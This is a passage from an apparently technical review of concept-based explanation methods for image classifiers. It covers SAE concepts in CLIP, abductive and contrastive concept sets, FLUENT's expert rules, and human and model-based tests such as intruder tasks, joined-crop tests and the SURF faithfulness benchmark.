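Kim and colleagues show that the top-scoring patches can mislead in another way, because each patch's activation in a vision transformer also includes information from the rest of the image. A concept can therefore be most active far from whatever triggered it. They trained SAEs on CLIP and found a concept whose strongest patches seemed arbitrarily placed. They traced its activation back to the pixels responsible, which showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and a ball with the digit 3 in a third. The concept apparently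 stands for "three". In another case, the strongest patch was in an irrelevant part of the background, while the activation came from spilled pills.

To test the tracing, they added patches to a blank image in order of estimated influence. In most layers, this restored the concept's activation faster than starting with the patches where the concept was most active. Concepts that were most active away from the patches influencing them were rare in early layers and more common in later ones, which explanations use most often. Tracing helps readers look at the right part of each image, but the images still come from the top of the ranking.

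A reader who misreads one concept in a graph will also misinterpret the lines attached to it. They might, for example, think a concept stands for wheels when it responds to any round object. A full VCC has about 20 concepts in its widest layer, and a concept typically connects to between 5 and 15 others. At ten lines per concept, that layer alone has about 200 lines. Kim and colleagues' main example shows only the five most important concepts per layer and a few that several classes share, which makes it readable but leaves out most of the computation.

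## Replacing weights with minimal sets of concepts and logical rules

A concept graph has a number on most of its lines, and a weighted sum has one for every concept. Two methods from 2026 explain predictions in a way that the reader doesn't have to combine numbers to understand. One lists sets of concepts that are enough to keep or change a prediction, and the other picks a rule built from "and", "or" and "not".

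### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a fire engine, and the activation contains three concepts: wheels, a ladder and red paint. They contribute 4, 2 and 2 to the class score. The only rival, "truck", scores 5 whichever concepts are present. Erasing concepts from the activation gives eight cases:

| Concepts kept | Score for "fire engine" | Prediction |
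|---|---|---|
| Wheels, ladder, red paint | 8 | Fire engine |
| Wheels, ladder | 6 | Fire engine |
| Wheels, red paint | 6 | Fire engine |
| Ladder, red paint | 4 | Truck |
| Wheels | 4 | Truck |
| Ladder | 2 | Truck |
| Red paint | 2 | Truck |
| None | 0 | Truck |

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if left unchanged, guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the others. The two here are wheels with ladder and wheels with red paint. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. The two here are wheels alone and ladder with red paint. A set is minimal if dropping any one concept from it means it no longer meets the definition, so ladder with red paint qualifies even though wheels alone is a smaller set.

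Researchers in formal logic first defined both kinds of explanation for input features such as pixels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues extended them to concepts in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Let z be the activation, k the original prediction, and b a list of ones and zeros that says which concepts to keep and which to erase. A set X is sufficient if

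head(erase(z, b)) = k for every b that keeps all of X

where the head is the part of the network that follows the activation. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set X for which

head(erase(z, b)) ≠ k for some b that keeps everything outside X

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. In the example, every abductive explanation must include wheels and either the ladder or the red paint.

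### Why removing one concept at a time can mislead

Earlier methods also erased concepts to see whether the prediction changed, but Canizales and colleagues object that these methods tested only one concept at a time. In the example, such a test would make only the wheels appear to matter. Erasing just the ladder or just the red paint changes nothing because the other is still there, but erasing both changes the prediction.

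The objection applies to any method that ranks single concepts by the effect of removing each one. CRAFT's Sobol index includes interactions but combines them into one number per concept, so the reader can't tell which concepts can substitute for each other. A k-means label or an RDX grid is less affected, because it describes what a model represents as similar rather than which concepts are necessary for a prediction. These formats can still show what the network represents as "ladder", but they can't show that red paint could support the same prediction without it.

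Earlier work also looked for sets. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) reviews work that estimates the probability that features are sufficient or necessary, including a method for tabular data, and work that defines the ideal explanation as a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

### Erasing a word from an activation

Canizales and colleagues use words as concepts. They insert each word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a wheel", and average CLIP's activations for these captions to get a concept vector. To explain another network, they learn a linear map from its activations to CLIP's and another back. They erase the concept in CLIP's space, map the result back and classify it with the network's head.

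They compare three ways of erasing. Their own, Ortho, looks for the nearest activation r that has a dot product of zero with each erased concept and an unchanged dot product with every other concept:

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, t lists the desired dot products, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC. For example, the activation (3, 2) and class weights (2, −1) give a class score of 4. If the vocabulary is wheels (1, 0) and road (0, 1), erasing wheels changes the activation to (0, 2) and lowers the score to −2. If the vocabulary contains "wheels on a road" (1, 1) instead of road, Ortho has to keep that concept's dot product at 5, so it returns (0, 5) and the score falls to −5. The effect of erasing a concept therefore depends on the rest of the vocabulary, as a concept's coefficient does in a weighted sum.

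SPLiCE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concept vectors, sets the coefficient of the erased concept to zero and adds up the rest. The rewriting changes the activation slightly even if nothing is erased. This often altered VGG19's predictions, so the researchers dropped SPLiCE for that network. LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change to the activation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. It must be recalculated for every combination of concepts.

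Ortho also leaves unchanged any part of the embedding that the concept vocabulary doesn't cover. With 300 concepts in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, that is at least 212 dimensions. If "taxi" is a sufficient set for the class "car", the prediction required both "taxi" and the information in these unchanged dimensions.

### From one image to a group of images

Checking sufficiency by the definition is impossible in practice, because keeping ten of 300 concepts leaves 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the others to erase. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. They then only need to check whether the prediction stays the same when they erase every concept outside the set.

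The assumption that a prediction will survive when other concepts are added to its abductive explanation often fails. In one test, only the concepts in widely shared abductive explanations were kept, and up to ten random others were restored one at a time. The original prediction survived in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the images. An abductive explanation found this way is therefore usually sufficient for the prediction but does not guarantee it.

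Contrastive explanations depend less on the assumption. The researchers prove that the single check identifies them correctly without it, provided that one also checks every smaller set. However, their faster search algorithm drops one concept at a time, so without the assumption it could stop at a set that still contains a smaller contrastive explanation.

Some related work offers stronger guarantees but has other restrictions. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) guarantees that every input matching the explanation gets the same class. It covers networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, and *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends it to more designs of this type. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) does not need the assumption about restored features and can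 explain any classifier, but its sets consist of pixels.

One image can have thousands of minimal sets. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one search found more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image on average. Canizales and colleagues therefore pool the results over a group of images with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified cars. They label each concept with the sign of its strength in the image, plus or minus, and count how many images share each signed set. A greedy search then picks a few sets that together apply to as many images as possible.

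### What the sets look like for CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19

They tested the method on photographs of animals and vehicles (RIVAL10) and on satellite images (EuroSAT), with up to 700 images per group and vocabularies of 150 to 300 words. These are some of the most common sets:

| Network | Images | Set | Kind | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars, classified correctly | Taxi (+) | Abductive | 86% |
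| ResNet18 | Cars, classified correctly | Wheel (+), barrier (−) | Contrastive | 89% |
| ResNet18 | Trucks, misclassified | Civic (+) | Contrastive | 75% |
| VGG19 | Cats, classified correctly | Milk (+) | Abductive | 57% |
| VGG19 | Deer, misclassified as cars | Traffic (+) | Contrastive | 100% |
| CLIP | Frogs, classified correctly | Reptile (+) | Abductive | 94% |

Every share reported for the misclassified deer is a multiple of 20%, so that group may contain only five images.

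For each of the four groups in the main analysis, at least one erasure method needed no more than five sets of concepts to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did. When the researchers split a group in half, the most common sets were mostly the same in both halves. These results suggest that the format is manageable, but the groups exclude images whose prediction stays the same when all the concepts are erased, and the vocabulary cannot explain those predictions. For CLIP on RIVAL10, this excluded at most a quarter of the images with each erasure method.

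The sets also depend on the erasure method. For the correctly classified cars, Ortho's most common contrastive explanation had six concepts and applied to 19% of the images, while LEACE's had two and applied to 89%. No erasure method was consistently better than the others.

Some sets make little sense, such as those with "fairy" and "coal" among the top explanations for satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly. Canizales and colleagues treat such words as possible signs that a network relies on irrelevant features, but a word may instead be a poor name for the direction it was assigned. Poor naming is a particular concern for VGG19, which had the most irrelevant concepts. When the researchers mapped its activations to CLIP and back without erasing anything, a separate measure of "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44. For ResNet18, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.65.

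Concepts with minus signs are also hard to interpret. For ships, one set combines a positive "bay" with a negative "velvet". The researchers suggest that the negative "velvet" rules out the other meaning of "bay", a horse's colour. This is possible, but they inferred it from the words alone.

A contrastive explanation such as "without sea and freight, this would not be a ship" is true only of the model's activation, though a reader may take it as a statement about the picture. In one experiment, the researchers used an image generator to remove the concepts named in such explanations from the photographs. If the explanations described the visible scene, the predictions should have changed, but 96% of the edited images kept their correct class. The removed concepts were still present in the activations, perhaps because the network infers them from context.

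### FLUENT: choosing among rules written by experts

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, start from rules that specialists already use. Their method, FLUENT, needs a list of concepts and at least one rule per class. For three groups of bees, the rules are:

- Bumble bee: fuzzy body and not dense hair on the hind legs
- Hairy leg bee: fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs
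- Green metallic sweat bee: pollen on the hind legs and green head and thorax and not fuzzy body and not dense hair on the hind legs

Rules can also contain "or". In a synthetic dataset with invented shapes, one rule requires Alorn or Vornex, together with Frib or Voop, and the absence of four other shapes.

FLUENT trains one classifier for the label and one for each concept on the activations of an existing network. Because these classifiers make mistakes, it doesn't simply look for a rule that matches their outputs. It scores each rule r by how well the outputs fit it, given known error rates:

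score(r) = P(predicted label | class of r) × Σ Π P(predicted concept | true concept) × P(true concept)

The sum runs over all combinations of present and absent concepts that satisfy the rule, and the product runs over the concepts in the rule. Each rule's confidence is its score divided by the total score of all rules.

Suppose the label classifier chooses "bumble bee", but the concept classifiers detect both a fuzzy body and dense leg hair, which fits the hairy leg bee. The label classifier gives this answer for 90% of bumble bees and 5% of hairy leg bees. The leg-hair classifier detects dense hair on 95% of the bees that have it and 20% of those that don't, and a third of all bees have it. The fuzzy body counts equally for both rules, so it cancels out:

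- Bumble bee: 0.90 × 0.20 × 2/3 = 0.120
- Hairy leg bee: 0.05 × 0.95 × 1/3 = 0.016

If the third rule is ignored, the bumble bee rule has the highest confidence, at 88%. If the leg-hair classifier gave false positives on only 2% of bees, the hairy leg rule would have the highest confidence, at 57%.

These confidences aren't true probabilities, because each rule's score uses only the concepts in that rule. This can favour shorter rules.

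FLUENT then shows what the concepts look like. For a concept that the rule requires, it blacks out one square of the image at a time and highlights the square whose removal lowers the concept's score the most. For a concept that must be absent, it finds the most similar reference image that contains the concept and highlights the concept there. For example, a reader can see dense leg hair on another bee and check that the bee being classified lacks it. If a rule contains "or", FLUENT highlights both alternatives even if only one is present.

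### How often FLUENT picks the right rule

Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 pretrained networks on 300 synthetic images and 600 photographs of bees. The synthetic data have two rules per class, so the right class doesn't settle the rule. The bee data have one rule per class. Five of the networks show the main patterns:

| Network | Synthetic: classifier's label correct | Synthetic: rule correct | Synthetic: rule's class correct | Bees: classifier's label correct | Bees: rule correct |
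|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, trained without labels | 94.7% | 54.0% | 94.0% | 63.3% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B (ImageNet-22k) | 99.0% | 94.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Predicting the right class does not guarantee finding the right rule. The ConvNeXt trained without labels predicted the synthetic class correctly 94.7% of the time, but its concept classifiers were only 56.9% accurate. It found the right rule 54.0% of the time, not much more than the roughly 47% expected from guessing between the predicted class's two rules.

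On the bees, the class implied by the rule was less accurate than the classifier's label for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, FLUENT chose a rule for a different class than the classifier's in 83 of the 600 photographs. It keeps the classifier's label in such cases, so the reader would see a label next to a rule that contradicts it. The average confidence for this network was still 0.967.

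The bee results may also be too favourable. All 600 test photographs were among the images used to estimate the label classifier's error rates. The correct concepts are assigned by species, so a bee counts as carrying pollen even if the photograph shows none. The researchers have not yet tested FLUENT with users.

FLUENT's main limit is that its rules interpret the evidence in expert terms but do not reconstruct how the classifier reached its label. With ResNet-50 on synthetic data, the label classifier was right 39.0% of the time, while the rules pointed to the right class 85.3% of the time, so the rules must draw on information that the classifier failed to use. A plausible rule can therefore accompany a label that the classifier chose for different reasons. The concept sets of Canizales and colleagues are closer to the network's own computation, because they come from changing its activations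 and rerunning its head.

### What a weighted sum still does better

In the fire engine example, a bar chart would show weights of 4, 2 and 2. The reader could not tell from the chart that the ladder and the red paint are interchangeable, because that also depends on the rival's score of 5. The minimal sets show that they are interchangeable without any arithmetic, and a rule can state it as "wheels and (ladder or red paint)".

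The sets don't show how close the decision was. The network predicts "fire engine" with a margin of 3 when all the concepts are present and a margin of 1 when only wheels and ladder remain, but both cases count as "unchanged". The sets also don't provide a total to compare with the network's output.

Both new formats depend on concepts that someone named beforehand. If the names fit, readers do not have to guess what a grid of images has in common. But a fixed vocabulary cannot reveal a pattern nobody thought to list, such as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts. The vocabulary of Canizales and colleagues is quite easy to extend, since CLIP needs no labelled images to produce a concept vector. Adding a concept to FLUENT requires labelled examples and usually a revised rule.

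Searching for minimal sets requires many erasures and checks per image, whereas a weighted sum at the last layer requires one pass through the network and a few multiplications once a dictionary exists. The fastest combinations processed 700 images in 5 to 10 minutes (less than a second per image), but stopped after 250 rounds without finding every set. Testing each image's sets on all the other images took about five hours on average with Ortho, and searches with LEACE often exceeded the ten-hour limit. Finding Kelly and Chockler's pixel sets takes about six seconds per image on a ResNet50.

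FLUENT's scoring takes little computation by comparison, since a rule with eight concepts has only 256 combinations to check. The larger burden is human work. The main synthetic test used 500 images with and 500 without each of the 16 concepts. With only 100 of each, ResNet-50's rule accuracy fell from 69.7% to 35.3%.

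## Testing whether an explanation can be misread

Readers who misinterpret a concept usually can't tell, because their interpretation fits all the images they have seen. Researchers look for these mistakes by testing explanations on people and on the model. The quickest test, and a sensible first one for practitioners, is to check whether the images in a grid visibly belong together.

### Finding the intruder image

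In an intruder test, people see several images of one concept and one image from outside that concept, and try to pick the odd one out. If the concept's images have nothing visible in common, people can only guess.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran this test on ACE in 2019 with 30 people and six images per question. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. With scores this close to the maximum, the test could hardly distinguish good concepts from very good ones. ACE also discards segments that fit their cluster badly, which makes the rest easier to recognise as a group.

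The task is harder when the intruder comes from the same class as the other images. For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops from one class, one of which belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting the concepts into sub-concepts raised the scores to 75% and 67%, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) reports 77% in a similar test of its own method, but the only participants were four of the researchers' coworkers.

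De Santis and colleagues ran a larger study for *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025). Their model, LCBM, learns a small set of concepts without labels and uses them to classify images. They compared it with BotCL, an earlier model of the same kind. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about each model. Some questions asked for the intruder among five images. Others showed four images of a concept and asked which further image belonged with them. The wrong options came from the same model's other concepts. Participants' accuracy was up to 25% higher with LCBM when finding intruders and up to 64% higher when completing the set.

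One of the study's sample questions illustrates the main weakness of intruder tests. As De Santis and colleagues note, people can pick the intruder either because it is the only bird or because it is the only animal with a black coat. Both groups answer correctly, but they would disagree about whether a white bird or a black dog belongs with the other images. The test can therefore detect when a grid has no common theme, but not when it has two. The monosemanticity score for SAEs has a similar limitation.

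Using the white bird as the intruder in one question and the black dog in another would show which property people had noticed, and the concept's coefficients for those two images would show which property the model responds to.

In a survey in *FaCT* (2025), people rated how interpretable 46 sets of images were. The survey's instructions use an example to show how marking the active region helps. The marks on one set cover only part of the black area, so the concept can't simply be "black", even though that seems a reasonable name at first.

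### Naming the concept

If two people find the same intruder for different reasons, they will probably describe the concept in different words. In the next test, people therefore name the concept.

In the ACE study, participants picked four segments of one concept over four random segments from the same class 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so people who saw the same segments disagreed on how much of the person the concept covers.

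In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) studied such disagreements in more detail, with five annotators and 12 bird species. They attached a small network to a bird classifier to reproduce each species' score from only five features. For each image, heatmaps marked the regions responsible for the most important features. The annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species mixed together, sorted them into groups that made sense to them, and named the groups.

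For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, often because the marked region was the edge of the picture or an unclear piece of background. They mostly agreed on which heatmaps to leave out, and agreed fairly well on how to group the rest. When the researchers paired each group from one annotator with at most one group from another, 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into paired groups. But the names of the paired groups had the same meaning for only 57% of these heatmaps. This rose to 98% when the researchers also counted pairs such as "wing" and "wing and eye", where one name covers part of the other.

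The annotators' groups did not match the network's features well. Depending on the species, 37% to 77% of the named heatmaps belonged to the most common group for their feature. People can therefore agree that a set of heatmaps shows wings even when the feature behind some of them also responds to other parts of the bird.

NMF concepts can have the same problem. According to *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), a single concept may highlight the body of an electric guitar in one photograph and the fretboard in another. A name that fits the first photograph would then be wrong for the second. A naming test should therefore include new images, on which participants mark where they expect the concept to be.

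High agreement can also result from vague names. If everyone calls all five concepts of a class "bird", agreement is perfect, but nobody can tell the concepts apart. The study design in *ConEx* (2026) accounts for this by measuring two kinds of similarity between descriptions. Different people's descriptions of the same concept should be similar, while descriptions of different concepts in the same class should not be. Participants also match a marked region to one of five concepts, as in the HU-MCD study.

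### Predicting the model's answer

People may name every concept correctly and still not know what the model will predict from them. Prediction tests check directly whether they know. Colin, Fel and colleagues developed a widely used version in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Participants study a few images with the model's predictions and explanations, and then predict its answers for new images. A baseline group trains without explanations. The original study tested heatmaps with 1,150 participants.

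Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure for ACE and CRAFT in three scenarios: a biased husky and wolf classifier, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a kit fox and red fox classifier that makes complex errors. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer correctly, averaged over three sessions.

| Explanations during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
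|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped a great deal with the huskies and wolves, especially when people also saw where each concept was in the image. With the leaves, it was only slightly better than the best heatmaps. With the foxes, people who had seen concepts did worse than people who had seen no explanations, and those who had seen ACE's concepts did slightly worse than chance.

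ACE's results show why an intruder test isn't enough. In an earlier study, people found its intruders almost every time, but in a later one, its concepts helped people only a little in two scenarios and apparently misled them in the third. The two studies used different images and classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

A prediction test can detect any misunderstanding that affects people's predictions, including mistakes in combining several concepts, but it doesn't show which concept was misunderstood. It can also miss a mistake if different interpretations lead to the same predictions on the test images. Suppose a model recognises wolves by the snow around them, and the test shows wolves only on snow and huskies only on grass. A participant who thinks the model uses the animals' fur will predict its answers perfectly. Including wolves on grass and huskies on snow would reveal the mistake.

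Ramaswamy and colleagues found that long explanations, with up to 32 concepts, make the test slower. To find out which concept confuses people, a practitioner could instead ask them to predict one concept's coefficient in new images, as Chiaburu and colleagues did.

### When people agree and are wrong

Suppose a concept responds to black coats, but its nine top images all happen to show black birds. Every participant might call it "bird", giving 100% agreement on a wrong answer. People who see the same grid and notice the same things first will tend to make the same mistake, so adding participants doesn't help. Their agreement shows that the grid is clear to people, but not that the model responds to the property they named.

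A sensible name for a concept can fail on a new image. De Santis and colleagues interpret one of LCBM's concepts as trucks, but the concept is also active in a photograph of a turtle, where it lowers the score for "turtle". Someone who knew only the concept's name would not have expected it to be active there.

Herdt and Otero Baguer describe a subtler case from medicine. Their network labels tissue in microscope images, and the example crops for several of its concepts show islands of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A reader would probably name these concepts "tumour island". But when the researchers used an image generator to synthesise pictures that match each concept, the pictures showed the edge of an island facing a particular direction, such as the lower right. The crops contained such edges too, but a reader would have no reason to think the direction mattered. Synthesised images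 can also mislead, but they are useful here because they don't depend on which examples a dataset contains.

Readers' confidence in an interpretation is no better a sign that it is correct than their agreement is. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw identical heatmaps confidently found evidence for opposite conclusions. Practitioners therefore also need tests that involve the model.

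### Joining the example crops into one image

If four concepts are supposed to explain why a network predicts "basketball", the network should also classify an image made only of examples of those concepts as basketball. Herdt and Otero Baguer turned this idea into a test.

To find the concepts, they take 500 images that the network assigns to the class. They weight the activation at each position by how much it contributes to the class score, drop the positions with negative contributions, and use NMF to extract four concept vectors. They then search 11.5 million crops of ImageNet training images for those whose activations are closest in direction to each vector. Finally, they stack the best crop for each concept into one image and give that image to the network.

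A standard ResNet50 predicted the intended class for 99.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This is not very informative, because the network already assigned many of the crops to that class. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore repeated the test using only crops that the network assigned to some other class. The network still predicted the intended class from the joined image for 91.1% of the classes. On every tenth class, a ResNet34 and a ResNet50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to images both reached 86%. Concepts from two early layers did not work, so the result depends on the concepts.

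A small example shows how four wrong answers can add up to the right one. Because the network averages activations over the image, the scores of a joined image are roughly the averages of the crops' scores. With two crops, they might be:

| | Basketball | Volleyball | Jack-o'-lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of a numbered jersey | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Crop of a round orange object | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Joined image | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

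Basketball is not the top-scoring class for either crop alone, but it is for the joined image, because each crop supports a different competing class. The network doesn't need to have learned that a jersey and a ball belong together to produce this result.

In the real basketball example, the network classified the four crops as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar. It classified the joined image as a basketball with 96% confidence. Two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, were enough for 87% confidence. Herdt and Otero Baguer see this as a bias, since neither crop shows anything specific to basketball. It fits with ACE's earlier finding that jerseys were important in a different network.

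The test found other questionable associations. One of the four concepts for "computer keyboard" shows cats in front of a monitor. For "orange", a pile of fruit and the edge of an orange ping-pong ball were enough for the network to predict the class with near certainty.

An advantage of this test is that it uses the crops a reader would see, not just the concept vectors behind them. If it fails, the crops are missing something the network needs. For "gazelle", for example, the network classified the joined image of crops from other classes as an impala with 95% confidence. If the test succeeds, the crops are sufficient, but the reader may still not know which property matters. As the researchers point out, a crop of a dog's head could stand for the whole head, the nose or the eyes. Blurring one part at a time and repeating the test could narrow this down.

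### Contrasting two similar classes

The joined-crop test also found a fault in an explanation that looks convincing to people. Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies are similar breeds, and the ResNet50 trained to resist small changes represents both mostly by dog faces. The grids for the two classes are coherent and easy to name. But when Herdt and Otero Baguer joined the crops for "malamute", the network gave husky a higher probability (42%) than malamute (26%), so the crops explained husky better than the breed they were supposed to explain.

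They therefore looked for concepts that distinguish the two classes. They train a linear classifier to separate activations that support malamute from activations that support husky. For each activation x, it computes

z = w·x + b

where z is positive on the malamute side. They then replace x with max(z, 0)·x, which removes activations on the husky side and gives more weight to those far on the malamute side. After that, they extract and display concepts as before.

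The network assigned the joined image for the new concepts an 81% probability of being a malamute. Only one of the four concepts showed a dog's head, while three contained grass. This suggested that the network associates malamutes with grass, which a reader could not have learned from the original grids.

To check this, the researchers pasted a picture of grass into the lower right corner of 128 images that the network had classified as huskies:

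| Change to the image | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Grass in the corner | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Black patch in the corner | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Crop with a malamute's tail in the corner | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Grass raised the probability of malamute slightly and the black patch did not, so the effect isn't just due to covering part of the picture. The tail had a larger effect. The contrast therefore identified a real influence, but its grids alone would have made grass seem more important than it is.

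Contrasting classes is most useful when a reader wants to know why the network chose one class over a close rival, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of the individual grids. Herdt and Otero Baguer tried the joined-crop test only on convolutional networks. The test also needs a varied collection of images, because photographs of aeroplanes, for example, are unlikely to contain crops that could explain the class "dog".

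### Checking whether the numbers lead to the prediction

The tests so far provide little information about the numbers attached to the concepts. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) presents SURF, a benchmark that tests these numbers. It is based on the idea that if a chart explains a class score, readers should be able to calculate the score from the chart.

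SURF does this with a surrogate, a simple formula that stands in for the reader's own arithmetic. For each class, it multiplies every concept's coefficient p by the importance α that the explanation assigns to it, and adds up the results:

estimated score = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ

In the earlier police van example, the formula gives 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, the correct score. If a chart showed TCAV scores of 0.9 and 0.2 instead of the weights, the formula would give 2.0.

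SURF compares the estimated and true scores for all classes, not just the predicted one. It reports the average error in the scores and an error in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the model's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the surrogate's are 50%, 40% and 10%, the probability error is 0.2. A probability error of 0 means the two sets match exactly, and 1 is the largest possible error.

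Earlier measures used more complicated surrogates. The surrogate for ICE rebuilds the activation from the coefficients and runs the network's last layer on it. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP, another extraction method, trains a small network to rebuild the activation. Kumar and Ahuja object that no reader could do such calculations, and that neither surrogate uses the importance scores shown in the explanation.

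They tested the measures by making an explanation worse on purpose. They started with a perfect explanation of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, using each class's own weights as its single concept. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. The probability errors were:

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
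|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's measure gave a larger error at each step. ICE's measure did not detect the random importance scores, and ConceptSHAP's gave random concepts a much better score than perfect ones, probably because its small network learned to compensate for them. With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still had the same top class as the model 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top class is a poor test of an explanation.

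Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of these methods is faithful. The SAE also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, but on one of them, VGG11, the error was 0.567. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both used few concepts, but MCD did better with more concepts.

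Some of the poor scores reflect a mismatch between the methods and the test. According to the supplement to the same paper, the benchmark used TCAV scores as the importances for ICE and Sobol indices as those for CRAFT, and neither is a share of the class score. The weights in ICE's formula for the logit might have done better. CRAFT and ICE also extract concepts from images of one class, while SURF applies them to images of every class. SURF also leaves out MCD's remainder because readers can't interpret it.

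These choices are defensible if the reader sees only the chart. For ICE and CRAFT, the result is best understood as a reason not to add up the bars, rather than as proof that the concepts are wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja also criticise the deletion tests that many other studies use. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may also affect other concepts. The altered activation can also be unlike anything the network normally produces, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real images. This objection about unusual activations also applies to joined crops.

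SURF works only at the last layer, and it doesn't test whether people understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the random-concept check has no error, but its only concept for "basketball" is the network's complete set of weights for basketball, so the reader learns nothing new from it.

### Matching tests to formats

| Format | Test with people | Test with the model | Mistakes that can remain |
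|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of top images | Intruder and naming tests, then predicting coefficients for new images | Joining the crops | Confusing properties that always occur together |
| Weighted sum | Predicting the model's answer | SURF, at the last layer | Misreading a single concept |
| Single concept | Matching a marked region to a grid | Binary success rate for RDX, SURF for subspaces | Overlooking variation within the concept |
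| Concept graph | Predicting what changes when a concept is removed | Removing an earlier concept and measuring a later one | Misreading a node and all its lines |

Most of the human evidence concerns grids. Prediction studies exist for weighted sums, but few test whether people can combine concepts they know only from images. HU-MCD also has a human study, while RDX, the coloured maps for block-sparse concepts and FLUENT's rules still need one. Evidence on graphs comes mainly from tests on the model, though people have rated CoE's paragraphs.
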